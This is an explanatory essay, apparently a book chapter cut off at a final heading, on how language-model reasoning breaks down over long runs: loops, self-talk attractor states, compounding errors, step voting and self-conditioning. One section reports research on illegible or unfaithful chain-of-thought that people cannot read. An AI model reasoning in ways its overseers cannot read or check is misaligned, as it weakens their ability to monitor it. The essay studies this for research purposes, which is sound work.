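Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave open thinking models problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 words or tokens appeared at least 20 times. At temperature 0, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of responses, and a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family looped in 37%. Another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, was trained to imitate the reasoning of the larger QwQ-32B. It looped in 30% of responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. OpenThinker3-1.5B's rate was 51% on the hardest problems and 13% on the easiest.

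A student that copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute the student's extra looping to imperfect learning, and describe two ways it leads to loops.

In the first, the model takes an easy step because the useful one is hard to learn. Suppose the teacher makes progress 70% of the time and restates something already established the other 30%. If the student can't distinguish the right next step from four others, it splits the 70% evenly, giving each of the five 14%. Restating still has 30%, so it is the most likely choice, and greedy decoding picks it every time. In general, this happens when p > (1 − p)/n, where p is the probability of the easy step and n is the number of options the model can't distinguish. Small transformers trained on a maze with these numbers kept returning to the start at temperature 0 and reached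 the goal in 5% of cases, although picking one of the five paths at random would have succeeded in 20%.

In the second, the model does move forward but makes the same mistake each time. OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 that are divisible by 22. It repeatedly made the same error, ran into a contradiction and started again. In a version of the maze where all five paths were equally good guesses, the trained model was slightly more likely to choose some of them, and this bias hardly changed from one visit to the next. At temperature 0, it took the path it chose most about 12 times on average and found the goal in 44% of cases. With some randomness, it found the goal in about 99%.

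These experiments suggest that the model's own earlier text is not the only cause of looping. In the maze, the model's second choice also tended to stay the same between visits. Greedy decoding never selects a second choice, so this preference was not just a reaction to what the model had already written. When Pipis and colleagues gave QwQ-32B the student's reasoning on one problem, up to the point where the loop began, it continued without getting stuck, so the student's text did not make the loop inevitable. Once a loop has started, though, each repetition raises the model's confidence in the next one. This is an example of self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to repeat mistakes that are in its context window. Including one looping example per thousand in the maze's training data was enough to push the probability of another lap towards 1.

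*Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) traces the same process in longer problems. A loop of sentences typically starts when the model can't solve a problem but doesn't stop. Words such as "But" and "Wait" become unusually frequent. The model then restates the same ideas in different words, and only later repeats whole sentences exactly. By then, most of its attention falls on the very beginning of the text and on the latest tokens, which are the repeated passage.

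This is almost the reverse of Kokotajlo's wandering chain, since these models stay on the problem and stop getting anywhere.

Raising the temperature breaks most loops but does not make the right step easier to find. In a version of the first maze where the teacher sometimes tried wrong paths, models at temperature 1 took 67 steps on average, compared with 25 for a perfect learner. Changing the training data worked better in the second maze. When the example walks were slightly more likely to take untried paths, the trained model stopped revisiting paths at temperature 0 and always reached the goal.

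The little direct evidence available suggests that reinforcement learning does not reduce looping, even though the model practises on its own text. Pipis and colleagues compared two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, one with a small amount of extra reinforcement learning, and found that they looped about equally often. Duan and colleagues measured looping rates of 41.2% before the extra training and 41.9% after it. The reward can also target repetition directly. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes a training method that treats repetition, hedging, abandoned approaches and contradictions as signs of overthinking. It judges each response against others in the same group, so as not to penalise solutions that need to be long.

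The best-known loop outside a laboratory came from Google's Gemini. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1173* dates the reports to between June and early August 2025. PC Gamer described one case in which Gemini repeatedly failed to fix a programming bug. It called itself a disgrace to its profession, then to its family, its species, the planet and all possible universes, and finally wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Logan Kilpatrick of Google called the problem an "annoying infinite looping bug". Duan and colleagues describe a similar sequence, in which a model reaches an impasse, then produces variations on one idea, then repeats the same words over and over.

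### Models talking only to each other

A different kind of breakdown can occur when models have no problem to solve. In the system card for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a report released with the model, Anthropic describes connecting two copies of the model and giving them only an open-ended instruction such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and their own existence. They moved on to effusive thanks and then to spiritual or poetic themes. By the thirtieth turn, most conversations had turned to cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, messages made of emoji, or blank space labelled as silence.

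In 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis, though five in six contained none. Anthropic had not trained the model to do this, and reported no other state like it.

This case is the closest of these to Kokotajlo's picture of a stream that drifts in a silly direction and ends in something near gibberish. Jake Eaton, who interviewed Anthropic's Sam Bowman and Kyle Fish for *Claude Finds God*, described it as "some sort of feedback loop". A plausible explanation is that both copies lean slightly towards the same themes and each reply strengthens the lean, while no user or tool brings in anything new. This would also explain why the conversation's length mattered. When the copies could end the exchange, they did so after about seven turns, usually with thanks and before the spiritual stage.

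Having a task made the state less common but didn't always prevent it. Anthropic also ran automated tests in which the model had a specific role or assignment, sometimes a harmful one. About 13% of these conversations reached the same state within 50 turns. One began with plans for a criminal network and ended in fragments of Buddhist-sounding verse. Much of the text before that state was fluent, so in these cases the model drifted from its goal as well as producing degenerate text.

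Later Claude models converge on subjects other than consciousness. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a 2026 model), gives the most common topic in 200 conversations for each of several models. The topic was consciousness for Claude Opus 4 (about 35% of conversations), the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (50%), and "performativity" for Opus 4.6 (46%). The figure for Opus 4 is much lower than the original 90 to 100%, presumably because a conversation can touch on consciousness without having it as its main topic. A conversation that converges on a subject such as performativity may still be perfectly readable.

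### Reasoning that people cannot read

Thinking models sometimes write reasoning that looks like gibberish and still reach the right answer. The text may have broken down, and the model succeeded despite it. The text may also be a shorthand that the model can use in later forward passes but people can't understand. Or the odd wording may be a harmless habit that training didn't discourage.

Reinforcement learning makes the last two possible, because it usually scores only the final answer. William Merrill, whose proofs with Sabharwal set out what written steps make possible, told Quanta Magazine (2026) that nothing guarantees those steps will be meaningful. In the same article, Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, doubted that reinforcement learning encourages reasoning that faithfully reflects how the model gets its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee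 Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) tested this by measuring how much the answer depends on the reasoning and whether the reasoning can be used to check the answer. Rewarding correct answers did not ensure either property, but both improved during reinforcement learning when the model had first trained on suitable examples.

The clearest attempt to tell broken text from useful text concerns R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In 2025, a researcher who writes as Jozdien reported that R1 often reasons illegibly. Jozdien gave it 100 hard science questions, three times each, and had another model, GPT-4o, score how illegible the reasoning was. Some of it was strings such as "different fates takeoffwhetherdenumg products". The blogger nostalgebraist suspected that Targon, the company running the model, had set it up badly. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*,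 nostalgebraist used the same code to send the same questions to R1 on a different host, Novita.

| | Targon (original run) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Answers graded correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Answers graded incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No response from Novita scored above 5 for illegibility. On the questions where the original reasoning had been worst, 78% of the original answers were incorrect, compared with 48% in the re-run. Accuracy rose without the strange strings, which suggests they were not a useful private code. Most of the gibberish in that experiment therefore probably came from faulty software around the model rather than from its training or the length of its reasoning.

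Jozdien found the re-run convincing and agreed that bad hosting had contaminated the results, but objected that illegible reasoning could be worse than legible reasoning and still better than none. In Jozdien's own check of 100 responses to each of 100 questions, legibility had little overall connection to correctness. nostalgebraist replied that the re-run compares illegible text only with legible text. Settling the question would require cutting off the reasoning where it turns illegible and making the model answer at once. The shuffled-token test by He and colleagues comes closest to this, and the models in it did need coherent wording.

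Bad hosting doesn't explain every case. nostalgebraist reports that the reasoning of o3, a thinking model OpenAI released in 2025, tends to start out odd but readable on the same kind of question and soon fills with phrases like "vantage parted illusions", while R1 on a properly configured server stays fluent even when its reasoning is long. The R1 experiment doesn't show whether these phrases serve any purpose in o3's reasoning.

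Newer models show a milder change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes Mythos 5's reasoning as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models, with more jargon. Anthropic also called it the most capable model it had trained, so the density evidently didn't stop it from working well. The replies of its predecessor, Mythos Preview, had a similar fault. According to Anthropic, they used shorthand and referred to things as if the user already knew them, though the model could usually write more plainly on request. A later pass with the same context window may be able to use notes written this way, even if an outsider might find them hard to follow. A pass that starts in a fresh window has less context, so it is closer to the outsider's position.

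### How often text breaks down

The most direct comparison across models comes from LoopBench, 700 problems that Duan and colleagues built to provoke loops. The problems include long division to many digits, large Tower of Hanoi puzzles and logical paradoxes. They counted loops of digits separately from loops of sentences, and also ran the same models on AIME 2025 for comparison.

| Model | LoopBench: digit loops | LoopBench: sentence loops | LoopBench: total | AIME 2025: total |
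|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 17.9% | 2.9% | 20.8% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 24.8% | 0.6% | 25.3% | 0% |
| Qwen 7B trained on R1's reasoning | 17.1% | 44.9% | 62.0% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-32B (thinking) | 26.4% | 4.3% | 30.7% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner (thinking) | 11.0% | 1.3% | 12.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (thinking) | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 4.4% | 0.3% | 4.7% | 0% |

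The first two models date from 2024, the year of Kokotajlo's forecast, and don't write long reasoning before they answer. They often looped on long strings of digits but seldom in sentences. On SuperGPQA, a broad set of graduate-level questions, neither looped in more than 0.5% of responses. Gibberish was therefore already uncommon in 2024 in single answers to ordinary questions. The models with high rates of sentence loops were small thinking models that learned by imitation. Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size overall, although in the family trained on R1's reasoning the total looping rate fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion.

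A looping rate of zero on AIME 2025 doesn't rule out occasional loops, because the benchmark has only 30 problems. A model that loops on nearly a tenth of such problems would still finish all 30 without a loop one time in twenty. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 also never looped on SuperGPQA, which provides a larger sample.

Companies' figures from actual use are lower still. In August 2025 a Google DeepMind spokesperson said that the Gemini bug affected less than 1% of the chatbot's traffic, Windows Central reported. *Answer Thrashing*, from the same online summary of the Mythos Preview system card, gives a 2026 figure for a related fault, in which a model keeps writing something other than what it has worked out. The fault appeared in about 0.01% of transcripts and was about 70% less common in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6. In one example the model had worked out that the answer was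 405 or 810 milliwatts, but kept writing 81.0 and commented, "I keep writing the wrong number!" Models usually recovered, but occasionally gave up and returned an empty answer.

Duan and colleagues' comparison dates from January 2026, so it doesn't cover the strongest models of late 2026. None of these figures gives the rate for agents that work for hours. A long run contains many responses, and a loop in any one of them could stall the run. But a harness can easily detect exact repetition and restart the step.

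## How small errors add up over many steps

An arithmetic error, such as adding $12 and $4 to get $14, is harder for a harness to catch than a loop. Such errors may be rare in any one step, but they accumulate over many steps. The best-known argument that long chains must fail rests on this accumulation, and it applies even to a model that never repeats itself or forgets its goal.

### The compounding argument

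Suppose a task takes t steps. The argument has three premises:

1. Every step succeeds with the same probability p.
2. The steps succeed or fail independently of one another.
3. Nothing repairs a failed step, so one failure spoils the task.

If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all t steps succeed with probability p^t. At p = 0.99, the chance that every step succeeds is 90% for ten steps, 37% for a hundred and 0.004% for a thousand.

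Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, turned this into a general objection to language models. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2023), his slides for a talk at MIT, he drew all possible token sequences as a tree, with the correct answers as a smaller tree inside it. If each token has a probability e of leaving the smaller tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He concluded that models that write one token after another "are doomed" without a substantial redesign. He used the same slide in a January 2024 lecture with the same title and, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, was still drawing this conclusion in September 2025.

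*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) applied the formula to the steps of a task instead of to tokens, and credited LeCun with similar assumptions. Steps are easier to work with, because LeCun's e is hard to measure. An answer leaves the tree of correct answers only when no continuation can make it correct. If the model writes "14" but can still add "that should be $16", and a corrected answer counts as correct, then the "14" was wrong but did not leave the tree. So e covers only mistakes that the model can no longer correct, and it may be much smaller than the rate of visible mistakes.

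The formula also holds without full independence between steps. The probability that every step succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success given that all the earlier ones succeeded, so the formula only requires that chance to stay at p. What happens after the first mistake doesn't affect the proportion of runs with no mistakes, even if one mistake makes the next more likely, as in the T²ε bound.

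### How long a chain can get

To find the longest task that a chain completes at a success rate s, set p^t equal to s and take logarithms. This gives t × ln(p) = ln(s), so the length is

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

With p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, H is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Success per step (p) | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
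| 0.99 | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Long chains are therefore fragile. A model that gets 99% of steps right would do very well on most tests, yet it fails half of all 69-step tasks. But small gains in p, the success rate per step, greatly lengthen the chain a model can complete. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds less than one percentage point to the single-step score and makes the chain ten times as long. When errors are rare, H at 50% success (the number of steps a model can complete half the time) is about 0.69 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the length.

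Sinha and colleagues used this to argue that tests made of short tasks can give a false impression that progress is slowing. A model that completes 64-step tasks half the time has a per-step success rate p of 98.9%. To succeed as often, it needs a p of 99.5% for 128 steps and 99.7% for 256. Each doubling in length requires about half the increase in p that the previous one did.

The formula also suggests one reason fine-tuning might disappoint at first. If a model starts at p = 0.9, training that halves its mistakes takes it from about 7 steps to 14, which is still too few for most tasks. Halving the mistakes of a model that starts at p = 0.999 adds nearly 700 steps.

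### A half-life for AI agents

Real work doesn't divide neatly into steps of equal difficulty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured tasks by the minutes that a person would need for them. The data came from METR, a research organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity, machine learning and general reasoning. Ord proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every one of those minutes, much as a radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying in every minute. The probability of completing a task of length t is then

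S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life, the length of task that it completes half the time.

METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. Horizons at other success rates are defined the same way. Ord's model predicts that the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon (ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32). For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

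The 90% horizon should be about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent that completes one-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 50 seconds. That would fit Kokotajlo's description of systems that do some impressive things but can't "do OK all the time".

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

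Ord found that this one-parameter curve fitted the data roughly as well as METR's own two-parameter one, though he had not made a formal statistical comparison. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. People's success declined more slowly. They completed about half of the tasks that took 1.5 hours, so a constant failure rate would predict about 6% at 12 hours, but they completed more than 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting their mistakes, but Ord also pointed out that mixing people of different ability would flatten the curve even if each person failed at a constant rate.

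### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate in February 2026. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp(−(t/c)^κ),

where c sets the overall length and κ describes how the risk changes. If κ is 1, the rate is constant, as in Ord's original model. If κ is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. It came out at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

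If an agent's failure rate falls over time as in a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6, it completes 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% under a constant rate. However, it does worse than under a constant rate on tasks shorter than that horizon. Its 80% horizon is only about 15% of its 50% horizon, and an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon is 99% reliable only on tasks of about three seconds. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% horizon about twenty times longer. Ord concluded that nobody really knows the 99% horizons.

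A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce κ below 1 even if agents don't become more reliable during a task. Suppose that half of all tasks have a constant 0.1% chance of failure per step and the other half have a constant 1.9%. The average is 1% at the first step. After 69 steps, most of the runs on hard tasks have failed, so 78% of the surviving runs are on easy ones and the average failure rate has dropped to 0.5%. After 500 steps, 30% of all runs are still free of errors, whereas a constant 1% failure rate on every task (p^t with p = 0.99) would leave only 0.7%.

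Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that when success rates decline with task length as METR's usually do, the failure rate within each task could be falling, constant or rising. Zhao used repeated runs of the same task to separate differences between tasks from changes within them. Suppose an agent succeeds 50% of the time at some task length. If it always solves half of those tasks and never solves the others, two runs of the same task will both succeed 50% of the time. If it has an independent 50% chance on every run, both will succeed 25% of the time.

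Zhao found no evidence in METR's repeated runs that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. For most of the strongest models, the estimates suggested that it rises, but this depended on which tasks were included. In the newer of two data releases, nine of ten such models showed a rise in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

These estimates also assume that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested that assumption with a chain of small calculations, in which each step multiplied the previous result by one number and added another. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version. Zhao gave 100 problems to Qwen3-8B, a small thinking model, eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when 24 more steps followed.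 With a second model, gpt-oss-20b, accuracy on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the drop in Qwen3-8B and about half of it in gpt-oss-20b, although they added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B.

Under Ord's squaring rule, a success rate of 87% at 24 steps implies 76% at 48, but Zhao's results imply that Qwen3-8B got all 48 steps right in at most about 22% of runs. Here p depended on the length of the task, so extrapolating from short tasks would have greatly overestimated success on long ones. The experiment used one kind of calculation and two small models, so it can't show whether agents' failure rates on software tasks behave the same way. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on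 long tasks.

### When a model can repair its mistakes

An early objection to the premise that nothing repairs a failed step appeared in the discussion *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed*, where one participant pointed out that a model can write a wrong answer in its working and then correct it. The chance that the final answer is right can therefore rise again as the text gets longer. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recounts that LeCun, when asked about self-correction in a 2024 interview, acknowledged that independence is a strong assumption.

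Another participant in the discussion defended a version of LeCun's conclusion without using his formula. If a model's log-probabilities differ from those of human writing by an average of δ per token, then human writers are about e^(δn) times less likely than the model to produce a typical n-token text that the model writes. With δ = 0.01, that is a factor of about 22,000 after 1,000 tokens. On this view, exposure bias gets worse the longer the model writes. The participant expected the model's grammar to stay correct indefinitely, because the internet is full of small mistakes followed by correct text. They expected scientific papers to be affected more, because scientists rarely publish their false starts.

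One reply was that a text can be extremely unlikely and still make sense. A model only needs to take a sensible next step from wherever it is, not reproduce a particular human text. Exposure bias is still a problem, but reinforcement learning can reduce it.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests replacing p^t with a model that has two states, on track and off track. Suppose a chain that is on track has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, and one that is off track has a 20% chance of returning. In the long run, departures and returns must balance. If π is the share of time on track,

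π × 0.01 = (1 − π) × 0.20, so π = 0.20 / 0.21 ≈ 0.95.

A chain that starts on track is on track after t steps with probability 0.952 + 0.048 × 0.79^t. This probability settles near 95% within about ten steps. After 1,000 steps, the chain has gone off track and come back about ten times on average, but it still has a 95% chance of being on track. The chance that it has made no mistake is 0.004%, as the compounding argument predicts.

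For a draft report, the relevant figure is usually the 95%, since only the finished version counts. For an order the agent has already placed, a later correction may come too late. Most tasks involve both correctable and permanent mistakes. If one slip in a hundred is permanent, the chain fails permanently about once in 10,000 steps. Its chance of success then declines exponentially again, but about a hundred times more slowly, falling to 50% after about 7,000 steps instead of 69.

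The chance of recovering from a mistake depends on whether anything reveals it. A program that crashes produces an error message. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, rejects an invalid step, and the software can then back up and try another. Nothing flags the $14 total, so the agent's chance of recovering from that mistake is close to zero unless it happens to redo the sum. Miranda proposes testing whether the two-state model fits real success rates better than p^t when a language model works with a checker like Lean.

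### Voting on every step

Voting can catch a mistake before it enters the notes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, ask a model for the same step several times and accept the first answer to lead every other by k votes.

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes agree on the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Swapping every vote turns it into a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, and multiplies its probability by ((1 − p)/p)^k. Since this is true of every winning sequence, the odds in favour of the right answer are (p/(1 − p))^k to 1. The probability that the vote goes wrong is therefore

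1 / (1 + (p/(1 − p))^k).

At p = 0.99, the odds are 99 to 1 for a single vote, 9,801 to 1 for a lead of two and 970,299 to 1 for a lead of three. The next table gives the resulting chance of completing 1,048,575 steps without error.

| Required lead (k) | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 2 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 35% |
| 3 | almost 0 | 34% | 99.9% |
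| 4 | almost 0 | 99% | over 99.99% |
| 8 | 98% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

The extra reliability takes few extra calls. A vote takes about k/(2p − 1) calls on average, which is just over four for k = 4 and p = 0.99. The required lead, k, grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs a lead only one or two votes larger.

This works only if the system votes often. A call that carries out 1,000 steps at p = 0.99 gets them all right about once in 23,000 attempts, so two calls would rarely agree on the right sequence. By Meyerson and colleagues' formulas, voting on blocks of 1,000 steps would take roughly 20,000 times as much computation as voting on each step.

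### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested the method on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks need at least 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, thinking models that wrote out the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

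The new system treated every move as a separate task in a fresh context window. The prompt contained the puzzle's rules, a strategy for solving it, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the resulting position, and the software passed the winning answer to the next step. The model was gpt-4.1-mini, a fairly small OpenAI model that doesn't write long reasoning before it answers. The researchers set k = 3, so each step took at least three calls and the whole run took more than three million. They chose this model partly because they calculated that other commercial models would have cost thousands of dollars more.

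The software also threw away any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. About one in a thousand typical responses contained an error, compared with around one in ten of those longer than about 700 tokens. Meyerson and colleagues found that the model's reasoning sometimes became confused, and it then analysed the same position repeatedly.

The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The model made many mistakes, but the software around it kept them out of the record. Three rounds of voting settled nearly every step, though one step needed 18. The result agrees with the formula, which gives a 99.9% chance of success at p = 0.999 and k = 3. It is also clear evidence against the idea that a chain of language-model calls must break down after enough steps.

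The Tower of Hanoi was unusually well suited to the method. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program can solve it. They supplied the strategy so that they could test only whether the system could carry it out. Each position has one correct next move under that strategy, so the software could compare votes by checking whether they were identical. Two good paragraphs of a report will almost never be identical, so a person or another model would have to judge whether they give the same answer. Meyerson and colleagues leave open which important tasks people can divide into steps this small.

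### When votes and steps are not independent

The voting formula assumes that calls make mistakes independently. Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on each of 10,000 random positions and found none that it got wrong both times. But over the full million steps, when the software accepted long responses and repaired badly formatted ones, the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would predict. Discarding those responses barely changed the average error rate but reduced these shared mistakes.

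Voting makes shared mistakes worse. If the model is right only 40% of the time on a confusing step, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of six gives it 8% of the time. One such step among a million is enough to ruin the run, even if the average error rate is excellent. On the shopping errand, suppose a product page mentions the delivery charge only in small print. Ten calls that read the page may all miss the charge and report a price of $12, so their agreement doesn't show that $12 is the full price.

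The steps also have to be separable, so that each call can start without the earlier text. In the Tower of Hanoi, the next call needs to know only the position of the disks and the previous move. Each call's error rate stayed about the same whether the puzzle was small or large. In Zhao's experiment with calculations, Qwen3-8B's error rate returned to the level of a short task when Zhao gave it steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24. But in practice something has to supply that correct result, and for many tasks, everything that matters can't be summarized as compactly.

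If each call has to read the whole history instead, all the answers in a vote build on the same earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues found that step accuracy, the share of steps carried out correctly regardless of what happened before them, falls over the course of such chains. They also found that combining parallel answers did not match the gains from using a larger model.

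## Why a model's own mistakes lead it to make more

A model's accuracy per step can fall during a run even if every step is equally easy. As the run goes on, the context gets longer, which can make the relevant facts harder for the model to use. The context also includes more of the model's own errors. Length and errors normally increase together, so a falling score isn't enough to tell which is responsible. In 2025 Sinha and colleagues separated their effects with a task that requires nothing harder than adding two numbers.

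### A running total

The model first receives a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn, the user gives it one word. The model looks up the word's number, adds it to the total so far and writes only the new total. If the total is 40 and "brain" is paired with −45, the right answer is −5. The user supplies all the knowledge and planning the task requires.

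The experiment has two main scores. Task accuracy is the share of runs with no mistakes so far. Step accuracy ignores earlier mistakes, so if the model had written 42 instead of 40, its next answer of −3 would still count as correct.

Sinha and colleagues tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the dictionary contained all the knowledge the task required.

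The models were nearly perfect at looking up words and at adding pairs of numbers when either was the whole task. When the user gave them the numbers and they only had to keep a running total, they did better than on the full task, but their accuracy still declined slowly. Most of the difficulty therefore comes from updating the total while also looking things up.

### Rewriting the history

To find out why step accuracy falls, the researchers edited the record of the conversation:

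1. They replaced the model's answers from the earlier turns with artificial ones in the same format.
2. They made a chosen share of these answers wrong.
3. They gave the model the word for turn 100 and checked whether it updated the latest total correctly.

If accuracy is lower at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when all the earlier answers are correct, the length of the context must be responsible. Any further drop when some of those answers are wrong is due to the mistakes, since the length has hardly changed.

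Both effects appeared, but only one shrank as models grew. When the history was fully correct, larger models were more accurate at turn 100, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. But these models still became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in their history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and found that it was stronger in larger models.

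They suggest that a model's mistakes lead to more mistakes because of the same ability that lets it learn from examples in its prompt. After a few correct examples, the likely continuation is another correct answer, but after a long series of wrong totals it may be another wrong one. Larger models are better at picking up such patterns, which would explain why size doesn't help. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't test it directly.

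Self-conditioning can't explain the first mistake in a run, because until then the history contains none. Qwen3-32B's drop below 50% task accuracy must therefore have another cause, such as ordinary slips or the growing context. Self-conditioning affects the rest of the run. For example, a model might get 1% of steps wrong while its history is clean and 10% once the history contains a mistake. Over 100 steps, 37% of runs would have no mistakes with or without self-conditioning, but self-conditioning would raise the average number of mistakes per run from 1 to about 4.3. The extra mistakes matter in tasks where the agent could otherwise repair the damage.

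### What removed the effect

Self-conditioning disappeared when Qwen3 models worked in thinking mode. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards success at the task, so it may weaken the model's habit of just continuing the context. Or the effect may vanish because the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns and the model thinks about each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

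Gemma3 models that were prompted to reason step by step, but not trained as thinking models, still self-conditioned. However, the researchers left the models' old reasoning in the context window, because the models stopped reasoning altogether when it was removed. The comparison therefore doesn't settle which of the two explanations is right. A better test would be to leave a thinking model's old reasoning in place, including its mistakes.

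Deleting old reasoning can also do harm. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open thinking model, compute a cryptographic checksum through 196 tool calls, copying four large numbers from each call to the next. With the model's past reasoning in the context window, 34 runs produced an answer and 71 did not. Of the 34 answers, 21 were exactly right. Without that reasoning, its success rate collapsed. Moving the same text into the model's ordinary replies did not help, so the model may depend on finding its reasoning where it was during training.

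Sinha and colleagues tried keeping only the most recent turns in the context window of models that don't think before answering. The fewer turns they kept, the longer Gemma3-12B stayed accurate. Dropping turns also shortens the context, so the improvement may not come entirely from removing old mistakes. The method suits this task because the next step needs only the dictionary, the latest total and the new word. Ordinary conversations often need little of the model's past text either. According to *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), replacing a model's earlier replies with one-sentence summaries often preserved the quality of its answers, as did keeping only the latest exchange. Both methods cut the context to about an eighth of its length.

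Asking the model to check itself worked less well. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the previous total at each turn and recalculate the whole sum if necessary. Gemma3 models did better at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner, and accuracy then dropped more sharply. Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while recalculating.

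### Thousands of steps in one answer

In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues gave the model many words at once and asked for the sum. They searched for the longest list that each model could handle with at least 80% accuracy. When the models had to answer immediately, none managed more than six words, not even DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K2. With thinking, the results in 2025 were:

| Model | Longest list |
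|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 words |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

GPT-5's figure corresponds to a success rate of about 99.99% per step, if the model can never recover from a mistake. GPT-5's chain of notes is far longer than the 15 turns within which Qwen3-32B failed, although in this test the model received all the words at the start.

Future models might learn to add such lists in a single pass, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the test but had the models multiply 2 × 2 matrices instead, where order matters. The models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but they could multiply many more with it.

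### False claims that bring further false claims

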